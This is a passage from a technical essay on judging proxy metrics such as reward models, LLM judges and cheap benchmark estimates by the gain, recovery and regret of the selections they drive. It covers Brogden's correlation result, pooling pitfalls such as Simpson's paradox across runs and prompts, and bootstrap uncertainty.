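Under some conditions, a developer can work out the gain from a correlation without replaying anything. Suppose that the true score rises in a straight line with the proxy, with random scatter around the line. A candidate whose proxy score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected true score of $\bar{y} + r\sigma z$, where $r$ is Pearson's correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true scores. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of $n$ proxy scores is on average $e_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values. So

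$$\text{expected gain} = r\,\sigma\,e_n$$

Selecting on the true score is the case $r = 1$, with a gain of $\sigma e_n$. The recovery is the gain from selecting on the proxy divided by this gain, which is exactly $r$ for any pool size.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates $e_n$, which is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 2.16 for forty and 2.51 for a hundred. If true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the proxy's correlation is 0.5, picking from ten candidates gains 7.7 points and picking from a hundred gains 12.5. A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 would gain 12.3 points from ten candidates, so in this case improving the proxy raises the gain about as much as producing ten times as many candidates.

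The expected regret, $(1-r)\sigma e_n$, also grows with the size of the pool. Going from ten candidates to a hundred raises it by more than half, even if the proxy is as good as before.

The judges tested by Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern fairly well. Their gain was 2.2 times as large with 40 responses to choose from as with 4, and the formula gives 2.1 if the correlation is constant. The formula can also be used to roughly interpret the 80% pairwise accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues found for small models. If scores are normally distributed, that accuracy corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81, so a developer who used the corpus that scored best with small models could expect about 81% of the possible gain.

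The link between correlation and recovery comes from research on hiring, where Hubert Brogden published it in 1946. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) restates the result and its two conditions. The true score must have a straight-line relation to the proxy, and the two scores must have distributions of the same shape. The average standardised proxy score of the candidates kept then equals the average standardised true score of the same number chosen by true score. Recovery is therefore $r$ for any fraction kept. This holds even if the distributions are not normal, because normality affects only the values of $e_n$.

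When either condition fails, Brogden recommends computing recovery directly at several thresholds and plotting it against the fraction kept. For the running example this gives:

| Runs kept | Recovery, Proxy 1 | Recovery, Proxy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 82% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 47% |
| 6 | 100% | 16% |
| 7 | 100% | -3% |

Proxy 1's Pearson correlation of 0.98 would imply a recovery of 98% in every row. That is about right if a developer keeps four or more runs, but badly wrong if they keep only one. A developer who used Proxy 2 to choose seven runs would do slightly worse than one who chose seven at random.

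Rescaling the proxy doesn't fix such a failure unless it changes the order of the candidates. Brogden also warns that a developer who picks the threshold where the curve happens to be highest needs fresh data to estimate the recovery there.

Measuring gain by averaging true scores assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Rank correlation doesn't assume this. Brogden thought the assumption was safe for quantities like the number of objects a worker produces but doubtful for ratings. It is also doubtful for a benchmark on which going from 90 to 95 is much harder, or much more valuable, than going from 40 to 45.

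### When the true score is pass or fail

A decade before Brogden's second paper, employers commonly judged a test by $1 - \sqrt{1-r^2}$, the fraction by which it reduces the error in predicting one person's performance. By this measure, a test that correlates 0.5 with performance is only 13% as good as a perfect one. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, argued that this measure made useful tests look worthless. They proposed asking what share of the people hired with the test would turn out satisfactory. Their tables give this share, assuming normally distributed scores and counting true performance above a pass mark as satisfactory.

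| Satisfactory among all applicants | Share hired | Satisfactory among those hired, $r = 0.5$ | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | top 30% | 74% | 48% |
| 50% | top 10% | 84% | 68% |
| 5% | top 5% | 24% | 20% |

The last column applies Brogden's ratio to their figures. For the same correlation, the ratio ranges from 20% to 68%, because a pass-or-fail score can't have the same distribution as a continuous test score. This matters when selecting among answers that are either right or wrong. Recovery is low in the last row, yet the test makes a hire nearly five times as likely to be satisfactory, so a developer whose good candidates are rare should look at both the gain and recovery.

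Taylor and Russell also show how far a large pool can make up for a weak proxy. When half of the applicants are satisfactory, hiring the top 20% on a test with a correlation of 0.5 gives 78% satisfactory employees. A perfect test gives 77% if the employer has to hire 65% of them.

### Why top-1 accuracy is a harsh test

Top-1 accuracy behaves differently from the other three measures as pools grow. With normal scores, a proxy needs a correlation of about 0.78 with the true score for an even chance of picking the best of ten candidates, and about 0.91 for the best of a hundred. For any correlation between 0 and 1, the probability of picking the best of $n$ candidates falls towards $1/n$ as the pool grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives simulated probabilities of 58% for two candidates, 18% for ten and 11% for twenty at a correlation of 0.25.

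The expected true score of the pick keeps rising as the pool grows. In a large pool, the proxy usually misses the single best candidate but picks one that is well above average. Missing the best of hundreds of candidates is therefore not a good reason to reject a proxy, because even a very good proxy usually misses it. Top-1 accuracy makes more sense for small pools in which one candidate is right and the rest are useless.

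### Sixty harnesses

In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) report both an agreement measure and the outcome of a selection. An AI agent repeatedly rewrites a harness, the code around a language model, to make the model better at classifying text. To reduce testing, they run each new version on a changing sample of the 130 validation examples and estimate its full score. That estimate is the proxy. After a search had produced 60 harnesses, they ran all 60 on the full validation set to check the estimates.

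| | About 7% of examples per harness | 20% of examples per harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman's rho | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| True rank of the pick | 10th of 60 | 12th of 60 |
| True score of the pick | 46.4% | 51.3% |
| Best true score | 47.8% | 54.7% |
| Regret | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

The estimates from the larger samples agree much better with the true scores, but the pick ranks slightly lower and has more than twice the regret. Miyai and colleagues conclude that even the smaller samples prevent a poor choice. There is too little data to support that conclusion, because a random pick from 60 would rank 10th or better one time in six, so a proxy with no information could easily have produced this result.

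The comparison omits the mean score of the 60 harnesses, which is needed to compute the gain from selection. Under Brogden's conditions, a rho of 0.62 implies a recovery of about 64%. The pick, which scored 51.3%, would match that if the average harness scored about 45%, but recovery would be only 40% if the average were 49%. The two columns also come from different pools, and the best harness in the first scores lower than the pick in the second, so the smaller regret doesn't mean a better harness. The full validation set includes the examples used for each estimate, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would on separate data.

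The method looks better on held-out test data. Over three searches, the harnesses chosen using 20% samples of the validation set averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.6% for those chosen using the full set. The difference is within the variation between searches, so the proxy did about as well as full validation with a fifth of the evaluation.

The experiments also show that a replay needs the right rule for ties. One simpler method tested every harness on the same eight examples, and 13 to 16 of the 60 harnesses tied for the top score. Choosing the earliest of them gave an average test accuracy of 45.2%, and choosing the latest gave 41.8%. A developer should run the replay with the tie-breaking rule they will use, or average over the tied candidates if they would choose at random.

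### Nine reward models

In the harness example, the outcome is the score of a single pick. Developers usually use a reward model to make thousands of picks and then train a language model on them, so the outcome that matters is the quality of the trained model. Frick and colleagues measured this for nine reward models in 2024. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another of the 16, then trained a copy of the language model to prefer the highest-scoring responses. People compared the nine resulting models and three models without this training in blind tests on the website Chatbot Arena, casting 12,190 votes.

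The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rating of 1178. The nine trained copies had ratings from 1172 to 1216, and four of them were slightly below the original. A ranking of the nine copies alone would not have shown that nearly half of the reward models brought no measurable improvement, because it would have left out the untrained model.

Frick and colleagues then asked which measure of a reward model, among those that take little compute, best predicted the rating of the copy trained with it. They took each measure's Pearson correlation with the ratings across all nine reward models. Accuracy, the share of human preferences between two responses that the reward model reproduced, was the best predictor, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Two other measures, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, had correlations with the ratings near zero.

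This result is not evidence against rank correlation itself, because the coefficients were computed on rankings of language models. Frick and colleagues had each reward model rank 20 language models by how often it preferred their responses, and compared that ranking with the human one. In training, a reward model instead ranks responses to one prompt, all from the same language model. A tau computed on pairs of responses without ties would have been accuracy on another scale, so it would have predicted the ratings equally well. The result therefore favours measuring agreement on the candidates among which the proxy actually selects. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, similarly suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank responses, such as training, and that Spearman's rho may suit tasks that rank models.

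Nine reward models is also a small sample. By Fisher's approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 on nine points runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. For a correlation of zero it runs from -0.66 to 0.66, so the two intervals overlap between about 0.2 and 0.66. The search covered 12 measures and 12 domains, so its best result is probably partly due to luck.

### One pick is a small sample

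One objection to replaying a selection is that the result depends on very little data. With all ten runs in the pool, Proxy 1's gain depends on run A's true score and the mean. If a lucky random seed had raised A's score by 6 points, the gain would have risen from 10 to 15.4, while tau would have risen only from 0.733 to about 0.778. The DPO study has a similar problem. It measures the final regret of the configuration that leads at each checkpoint. Regret sometimes reached zero long before training ended, but it didn't fall steadily, and the best checkpoint for choosing a configuration differed between model sizes.

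The natural reply is to average over many random pools, so that more candidates contribute to the result. In pools of three from the running example, A is picked 30% of the time, B 23%, C 18% and D 13%, so no single run accounts for most of the picks.

Park, Lee and colleagues used this method with far more data in *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search* (2020). Their proxy estimates how accurate an image classifier will be without training it, using copies with random weights. They had true accuracies for about 423,000 networks. They drew ten random sets of 10,000 networks, found the best true accuracy among the ten networks with the highest proxy scores in each set, and averaged the results.

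The proxy's Kendall's tau could match or beat that of training each network for 4 or 12 epochs, which takes much more computation. But the networks it found were at best as accurate as those found with 4 epochs of training and less accurate than those found with 12, so a developer who had compared only the values of tau would have chosen the wrong method. Park and colleagues traced part of the problem to good networks with few or no residual connections (links that let data skip layers). Such networks start badly and improve a great deal with long training, and the proxy gave them low scores.

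However, resampling doesn't add data. The candidate with the highest proxy score is picked from every pool that contains it, a share $n/N$ of all pools. In pools of nine from ten runs, A is picked nine times out of ten, and the average is hardly more reliable than a single replay. To estimate the gain from pools of ten, a developer should score many more than ten candidates. With fifty, the top one would be picked in a fifth of the pools. Park and colleagues had enough networks that any one of them appeared in only about 2% of possible sets.

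Regret and recovery also depend on the best true score in the pool, which tends to be too high because true scores contain noise. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) studies how large this bias can get. For ten equally good candidates with independent noise from the same distribution, the bias is at most 2.06 standard errors, according to a classical bound the paper cites. If the noise is normal, the bias is 1.54 standard errors. With a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten equally good runs would therefore appear about 3 points better than the average. A developer would measure an average regret of about 3 points for any proxy that picked independently of the noise, even though no other pick would have been better.

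Selection gain compares the pick's true score with the mean, not the maximum, so it doesn't have this bias if the true scores come from data not used for the proxy or the selection. To estimate recovery too, a developer can split the test questions for the true score in two, find the best candidate with one half, and score it with the other. This removes the upward bias, but the estimate of the best score will tend to be slightly low because the candidate that wins on one half may not be the real best.

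## Whether runs, checkpoints and prompts can be pooled

Pooling runs, checkpoints or prompts adds data points, which makes any statistic steadier, but the statistic may have little to do with the decision the developer has to make. A developer with only three runs can plot nine points by scoring three checkpoints from each, and someone testing a judge can put the responses to thousands of prompts into one table. Many of the pairs in a pooled table are ones the developer will never choose between, such as an early checkpoint of one run and a late checkpoint of another, or the answers to two different questions.

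### Three runs with three checkpoints each

In this made-up example, each cell gives a checkpoint's proxy score and then its true score.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 10, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 40 |
| Run 2 | 14, 18 | 24, 28 | 34, 38 |
| Run 3 | 18, 16 | 28, 26 | 38, 36 |

Nine checkpoints make 36 pairs. No single kind of pair has a tau of 0.5, but tau over all 36 is 0.5, which makes the proxy look moderately useful.

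| Kind of pair | Pairs | Concordant | Tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same run, different steps | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Same step, different runs | 9 | 0 | -1 |
| Different runs and steps | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 27 | 0.5 |

Within-group agreement counts only pairs from the same group, while between-group agreement compares the groups' averages. If the groups are runs, the within-group tau is 1. The between-group tau is -1, and run 3 has the highest average proxy score (28) but the lowest average true score (26). A developer can therefore rely on this proxy to choose a checkpoint within a run, but using it to choose among the three finished runs will give them the worst one.

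The example also shows Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. At each step, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true score, but in the pooled table it goes with a higher one. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes the same problem in data on online behaviour, where trends in the whole population can differ substantially from those in its subgroups.

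Saving more checkpoints makes the pooled figure more misleading. If the pattern continued for ten steps, the pooled tau would be 0.86, and for a hundred steps it would be 0.99, while the tau among runs at the same step would still be -1. The extra checkpoints add no new runs, but they add many pairs from different steps, all of them easy to rank correctly.

Selection gain can also mislead if it is measured over the wrong pool. Of all nine checkpoints, the last one of run 3 has the best proxy score. Its true score is 36 and the mean of the nine is 28, so the gain is 8 points and the recovery (the share of the possible gain) is 67%. But a developer who would use a final checkpoint anyway should compare 36 with the mean of the three final checkpoints, which is 38, so selecting by the proxy gives a true score 2 points below that mean.

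Even the perfect agreement within runs deserves some suspicion, because true scores usually rise during training, and anything else that rises, such as the step number, will agree with them. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests a score meant to predict how far a small disturbance to training will spread. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the score's correlation with the measured spread was 0.64, while the learning rate's was 0.98.

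*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) handles checkpoints more carefully by computing a correlation within each run and averaging over runs with equal weight, so that each run counts as one observation. It reports how many runs had a positive correlation. It also removes the straight-line trend over training from both the proxy and the true score, then correlates what is left. If the two still agree, the proxy reflects more than the number of training steps.

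### Pools of trained models

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney found Simpson's paradox in a set of networks released for a contest to predict how well each would do on new data. They compared two families of proxies computed from a network's weights. "Scale" metrics worked well over the whole set but could do poorly among networks of the same depth that differed in their regularization settings. "Shape" metrics worked well within each depth but could do poorly when networks of different depths were pooled. A developer choosing a depth might therefore need a different proxy from one choosing regularization settings, and a single pooled coefficient would mislead one of them.

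*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found that some proxies trivially get a high tau over a varied set of models. It therefore computes tau within small groups of models that are identical except for one setting, such as batch size. Averaging over the groups for each setting gives one tau per setting, and averaging those gives an overall score. The tau for batch size is probably more useful than the overall score to a developer who is about to change only the batch size.

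Pooling is safer when the groups lie on the same curve. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for over 6,000 language model checkpoints. Checkpoints trained on the same data fell on one curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but it barely moved with changes to model size, optimizer settings or even architecture, from a transformer to the very different Mamba.

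On this evidence, a developer checking loss as a proxy could pool models of different sizes and architectures, but only if they were all trained on the same corpus. Models trained on different corpora may have equal loss on general text and still perform differently on the benchmarks. The true score in that study was also a loss, so the result may not carry over to accuracy.

Patel and colleagues found that loss agreed with accuracy much more closely within one run than across models. Over the first 80,000 steps of a pretraining run, a curve fitted to cross-entropy loss followed HellaSwag accuracy with an $R^2$ above 0.9. Across 18 finished models from six families, loss had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Some of the gap may come from the difference in benchmarks. Patel and colleagues also found that no single proxy was best at all three of ranking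 model families, ranking corpora and forecasting the rest of a run.

### Easy and hard prompts

When the candidates are responses, the groups are usually prompts. Nearly every response to an easy prompt is good, so a judge that gives higher scores to responses to easy prompts will agree with the true score across the whole table, even if it can't correctly rank two responses to the same prompt.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of a confidence score that is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers to the same question. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and the score is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. If half the answers are to easy questions and ties get half credit, the score is 95% accurate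 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in pairs drawn from the whole table. Its accuracy falls to 50% when both answers are to the same question, because their scores are always tied.

One study found a milder version of this in votes among a model's answers, weighted by the model's confidence. The study compared four ways of measuring confidence and averaged the results over nine models and four datasets. The best-calibrated method reduced the number of answers needed by only 10%, while the method that best separated right from wrong answers to the same question reduced it by 46%. Ranking the four methods by how well they separated right from wrong answers to the same question gave the same order as ranking them by this reduction. Four methods is a small test, since a random ranking would match one time in 24.

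In their work on translation metrics, DiIanni and Deutsch include a dummy metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Its Pearson correlation with human scores over all translations was 0.262, higher than BLEU's 0.149, but among translations of the same sentence it was zero. The dummy's scores reflected how hard each sentence is to translate, which doesn't help someone choose between translations of it.

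### Five thousand prompts

Landesberg measured how much this matters for a judge that picks the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two responses came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the true score was a reference label supplied with the data.

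| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 | – |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |

Random picking would give a top-1 accuracy of about 25%. The judge therefore helps, but much less than a correlation of 0.47 suggests.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. To see what this does to the correlation, let $b_S$ and $b_O$ be those two shares, $r_b$ the correlation between the prompts' averages, and $r_w$ the correlation within prompts. Then

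$$r = r_b\sqrt{b_S\,b_O} + r_w\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}$$

With these figures, the first square root is 0.77 and the second is 0.22. The within-prompt part contributes only 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, so the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good responses. If the shares and the prompt averages stayed the same, a judge that could not compare responses to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and a perfect within-prompt correlation would raise it only to 0.63.

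The 20,000 responses form about 200 million pairs. Only 30,000 of these, or about one in 6,700, pair two responses to the same prompt.

The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it tied two responses to the same prompt in 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference labels. Under Brogden's conditions, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would give a recovery of 27%, so ties may explain much of the shortfall. The number of available scores is probably not the main problem, because in Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The judge seems to give similar responses the same score even when it could give them different ones.

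The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations was smaller where prompts differed less. On a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

Choosing the right grouping doesn't help if the candidates within each group are unrealistic. Landesberg's data also included a deliberately bad response to each prompt. Adding those responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing between ordinary responses.

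### Asking the judge to compare directly

If the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty can't help it. Landesberg had GPT-5 do this for 7,000 pairs and compared its choices with those implied by the separate scores.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy, ties counted as half | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

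In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference labels were not. The direct comparison gave a preference in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often tell the responses apart, and scoring them separately had hidden this.

Landesberg cautions that these recoveries aren't comparable with the main result, because picking the better of two responses is easier than picking the best of four, and that 500 of the pairs set an ordinary response against a deliberately bad one. Near-perfect accuracy on those 500 raised the overall recovery. However, both methods judged the same pairs, and if direct comparison got all 500 right, its accuracy on the other pairs was still about 79%.

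More seriously, the improvement disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four responses. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for direct comparison and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Direct comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the conditions must have differed a great deal. Landesberg concludes that developers should test direct comparison on the number of responses they will choose among.

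### Seventy-six checkpoints and four final runs

A validation table can mix these kinds of evidence even when every entry is correct. In *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrite programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training on earnings. In real data, nobody can observe what a trained person would have earned without the training, so the true error of an estimate is unknown. Wang, Zhao and Chen built proxies from observable data and tested them on benchmarks where the true effects are known.

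| Benchmark | What they compared | Correlation | Points | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IHDP | Combined scores of final runs | 0.97 (Pearson) | 4 | 0.03 |
| LaLonde | Combined scores of final runs | 0.77 (Pearson) | 4 | 0.23 |
| ACIC 2016 | Combined scores of final runs | 0.50 (Pearson) | 3 | 0.67 |
| ACIC 2022 | One part of the proxy, at checkpoints | 0.99 (Spearman) | 76 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |

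The last row has by far the strongest correlation, but it covers a narrower question. Each program on ACIC 2022 reports an interval that should contain the true effect 90% of the time. The proxy component measures how often the interval contains an estimate of the effect made from observable data. Wide intervals tend to contain both the estimate and the true effect, and narrow ones tend to miss both, so a high correlation is unsurprising.

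The 76 points are also not independent. The project ran about 36 searches on this benchmark, so some checkpoints must come from the same search, and the tiny p-value doesn't account for that. Programs can change a lot during a search. In one, the share of intervals containing the true effect rose from 0.40 to 0.90. As in the virtual cell campaign, a proxy that just follows this rise is enough to produce a high correlation.

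The 0.99 is good evidence that a developer can use this component to see whether a search is producing honest intervals. It doesn't help much in judging which finished program has the smallest error, because that also depends on the rest of the proxy.

The other three rows compare final runs, which is the right comparison for choosing among finished programs, but they have too few points to show whether the proxy tracks the true score. With four points, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from strongly negative to nearly 1. The ACIC 2016 row has only three points, and one of them used a modified proxy.

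For a developer deciding whether to let the proxy guide a search, the results of the searches are more informative than any of the four correlations. On ACIC 2022, 83% of the settings guided by the proxy produced a program with a lower error than the standard method used for comparison, but on ACIC 2016 none did.

### When the pool is the decision

Pooling is right when the developer chooses from the whole pool. Suppose a company can afford to have people check 1,000 of a model's 20,000 answers and wants to find the worst ones. It is choosing from all 20,000, and a judge that recognises hard prompts is useful because hard prompts produce bad answers. The relevant figure is therefore the overall correlation of 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would understate the judge's usefulness. Similarly, a developer who could deploy any of the nine checkpoints in the example should include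 all nine in the comparison.

Translation researchers have long used several groupings for this reason. Their data form a grid, with one row for each source text and one column for each translation system. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish agreement over the whole grid, within rows and within columns. WMT mostly measured agreement within rows, switched to the whole grid in 2021 and reported all three in 2022. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) still uses these groupings and argues that such a measure should be classified by its meaning and intended use.

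Pooled correlations can also be adequate for comparing judges on the same prompts. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts, and overall correlation ranked them in the same order as recovery, although it was misleading about how much each judge would help. Within-prompt correlation reversed one pair, but their recoveries were only 4 points apart.

The statistical argument for pooling is also sound, since a coefficient computed on four responses is very unstable. DiIanni and Deutsch point out that if every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a trivial error, that translation becomes an extreme outlier in the sentence's correlation. But a developer can get a stable figure without comparing responses to different prompts by counting the concordant and discordant pairs within each prompt, adding up the counts over all prompts, and computing one tau from the totals. A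 thousand prompts with four responses each give 6,000 within-prompt pairs.

### Matching the grouping to the decision

A pair of candidates belongs in the calculation only if the developer might have to choose one of them over the other.

| Decision | What to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Which checkpoint of a run to keep | Checkpoints of the same run |
| Which finished run to use | Final checkpoints of different runs |
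| Which runs to stop early | Proxy scores at the stopping step with final true scores, across runs |
| Which response to show | Responses to the same prompt |
| Which model to use | Models' average scores over the same prompts |
| Which answers to send for checking | All answers |

A developer may not know whether pooling would do harm, for example when they have eight runs and want to include the intermediate checkpoints. To find out, they need true scores for several runs at several matching steps, or for several responses to each of several prompts, so that they can compute tau separately for each kind of pair, as in the nine-point example. Pooling is reasonable if the values are close, allowing for uncertainty estimated by resampling whole runs. Otherwise, the developer should use only the kind of pair that the decision compares.

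If the budget doesn't cover a full grid, the developer should use it to score the kind of pair they need to decide between. If they want to know whether they can use a proxy to choose between runs, they will learn more from a true score for one more finished run than from true scores for many more checkpoints of existing runs.

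## How far noise and small samples limit the answer

One objection to selection gain is that, even if it suits the decision best, nobody can measure it well enough. Developers often have true scores for only a few dozen candidates, and each score contains some error. Kendall's tau uses every pair of candidates, whereas near-threshold agreement uses a small part of the table, and the gain from picking one winner depends on a handful of runs. On this view, a developer with little data should use the summary they can estimate, even if it suits the decision less well.

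Tau itself is less certain than it looks. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give a standard approximation, which for a 95% interval on $n$ candidates is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}\tau \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.437}{n-4}}\right)$$

Suppose a developer observes a tau of 0.6, which means that the proxy orders 80% of pairs correctly.

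| Candidates | 95% interval for tau | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 58% to 92% |
| 25 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 69% to 88% |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 73% to 85% |
| 200 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 77% to 83% |

These ranges are only a guide because the approximation assumes normally distributed scores. The second row corresponds to the 80% accuracy of small models on the 25 DataDecide recipes, where the real uncertainty is probably larger because the recipes overlap. If a developer has 50 candidates but looks only at the best ten, the first row applies instead of the third.

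The gain from a single pick is noisier still. If both scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8, picking from ten candidates gains an average of 1.23 standard deviations of the true score, but the gain varies between pools with a standard deviation of about 0.69. With forty candidates split into four separate pools of ten, the average gain has a standard error of about 0.35, or 28% of the gain. The standard error of tau over the same forty candidates is about 12% of tau.

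Even a precise tau may measure the wrong thing. In the running example, a developer could add many more runs with the same pattern, and tau would still not show that Proxy 1 picks the worst of the top four. If the plot shows a straight line with no bend at the top, the developer can use the correlation to estimate the gain as $r\sigma e_n$. This estimate is steadier because it uses every candidate. If the plot does bend, the formula is wrong, and only more true scores near the top will help.

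### Three sources of error

The result depends on which candidates the developer happened to try. Another ten runs from the same team would give a different tau, even if every score were exact.

A run's score also depends on which questions are in the test. A benchmark of 200 questions is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so a run can do well on those 200 by luck.

The third source is the training seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores. A developer who will retrain the winning recipe at full size should treat this difference as noise, because the benefit of a lucky seed won't carry over. If they will deploy the finished model instead, the difference doesn't count as error, because the model keeps that benefit.

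Repeating every run with several seeds takes a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* looked for a measure of noise that takes less by training twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore use the last checkpoints of one run to see which benchmarks are noisy. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are the same size, so the spread between checkpoints can't be used directly as an error bar for differences between runs.

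The same study used this measure to predict which benchmarks support good decisions. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise is the standard deviation of scores over the final checkpoints, each divided by the average score. The researchers computed both on small models trained on the DataDecide recipes, then checked how often those models ranked pairs of recipes in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. The ratio of signal to noise correlated with this rate of agreement ($R = 0.791$, $R^2 = 0.626$), but neither signal nor noise did by itself.

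The ratio is useful because a developer can compute it without large models. On ARC Challenge, a single 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 percentage points in its last 30 checkpoints, so a one-point lead on that benchmark means little. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduced the noise and consistently improved the decisions. The correlation of 0.791 may be slightly inflated, since the researchers compared about twenty definitions of signal and kept the one that correlated best, but many of the others gave similar results.

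### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data as if they were the whole population and drawing new samples from them. For tau on ten runs, the procedure is:

1. Draw ten runs at random from the ten, with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute tau on the drawn runs, leaving out any pair that consists of two copies of one run.
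3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times and record each tau.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Only the second step changes for selection gain. The developer applies the selection rule to the drawn runs, then subtracts the mean true score of all the drawn runs from the mean true score of the selected runs. If they will choose from pools of three, they average the gain over many pools of three within each resample.

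Leaving out the copies matters because a resample of ten runs contains only about 6.5 distinct runs on average. On average, one pair in ten is two copies of the same run, which tie on both scores even though the original data had no ties. If those pairs stay in tau-a's denominator, Proxy 1's average tau over the resamples is 0.66 instead of 0.733. The accuracy measure that gives credit for matching ties rises from 0.867 to 0.88. Tau-b avoids both shifts because it drops pairs that tie on both scores. With $n$ candidates, copies of the same run make up $1/n$ of the pairs on average, so the effect is very small in large populations.

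Kiriliouk, Segers and Tsukahara (2019), in *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas*, avoid the ties in another way. To make each new data point, they choose a run at random and draw two fresh values, one near its rank on each score. They then rank the new points and compute the statistic. The random shifts prevent ties, but they also weaken the agreement in small samples. With ten runs, a run in the middle of the table typically moves by about one and a half places in each ranking. Because the method keeps only ranks, a developer can't use it to estimate a gain in points.

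### Why an interval for one winner is unreliable

When the developer keeps only the top run, the bootstrap result depends on the true scores of just a few runs. Run A ranks first on Proxy 1 in the 65% of resamples that contain it, B in 24%, C in 8% and D in 2%. The 95% interval for the top run's true score is therefore 61 to 68, with the observed value of 61 at the lower end. A new run with a proxy score of 92 could have a true score of 40, but the interval doesn't reflect that because the table contains no such run.

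Resampling test items instead of runs has a subtler problem, which Hall and Miller (2009) analyse in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*. Suppose two runs are equally good, so each would come first in half of all possible tests. On the actual test, one leads by luck. The bootstrap resamples the observed scores, so it adds new noise around that lead instead of around a tie.

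If two runs are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the share of resamples in which the first run wins is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100%. One time in ten, it will be above 95% or below 5%, and the developer will feel sure about a difference that doesn't exist. A longer test doesn't solve this, because the lead that arises by chance and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

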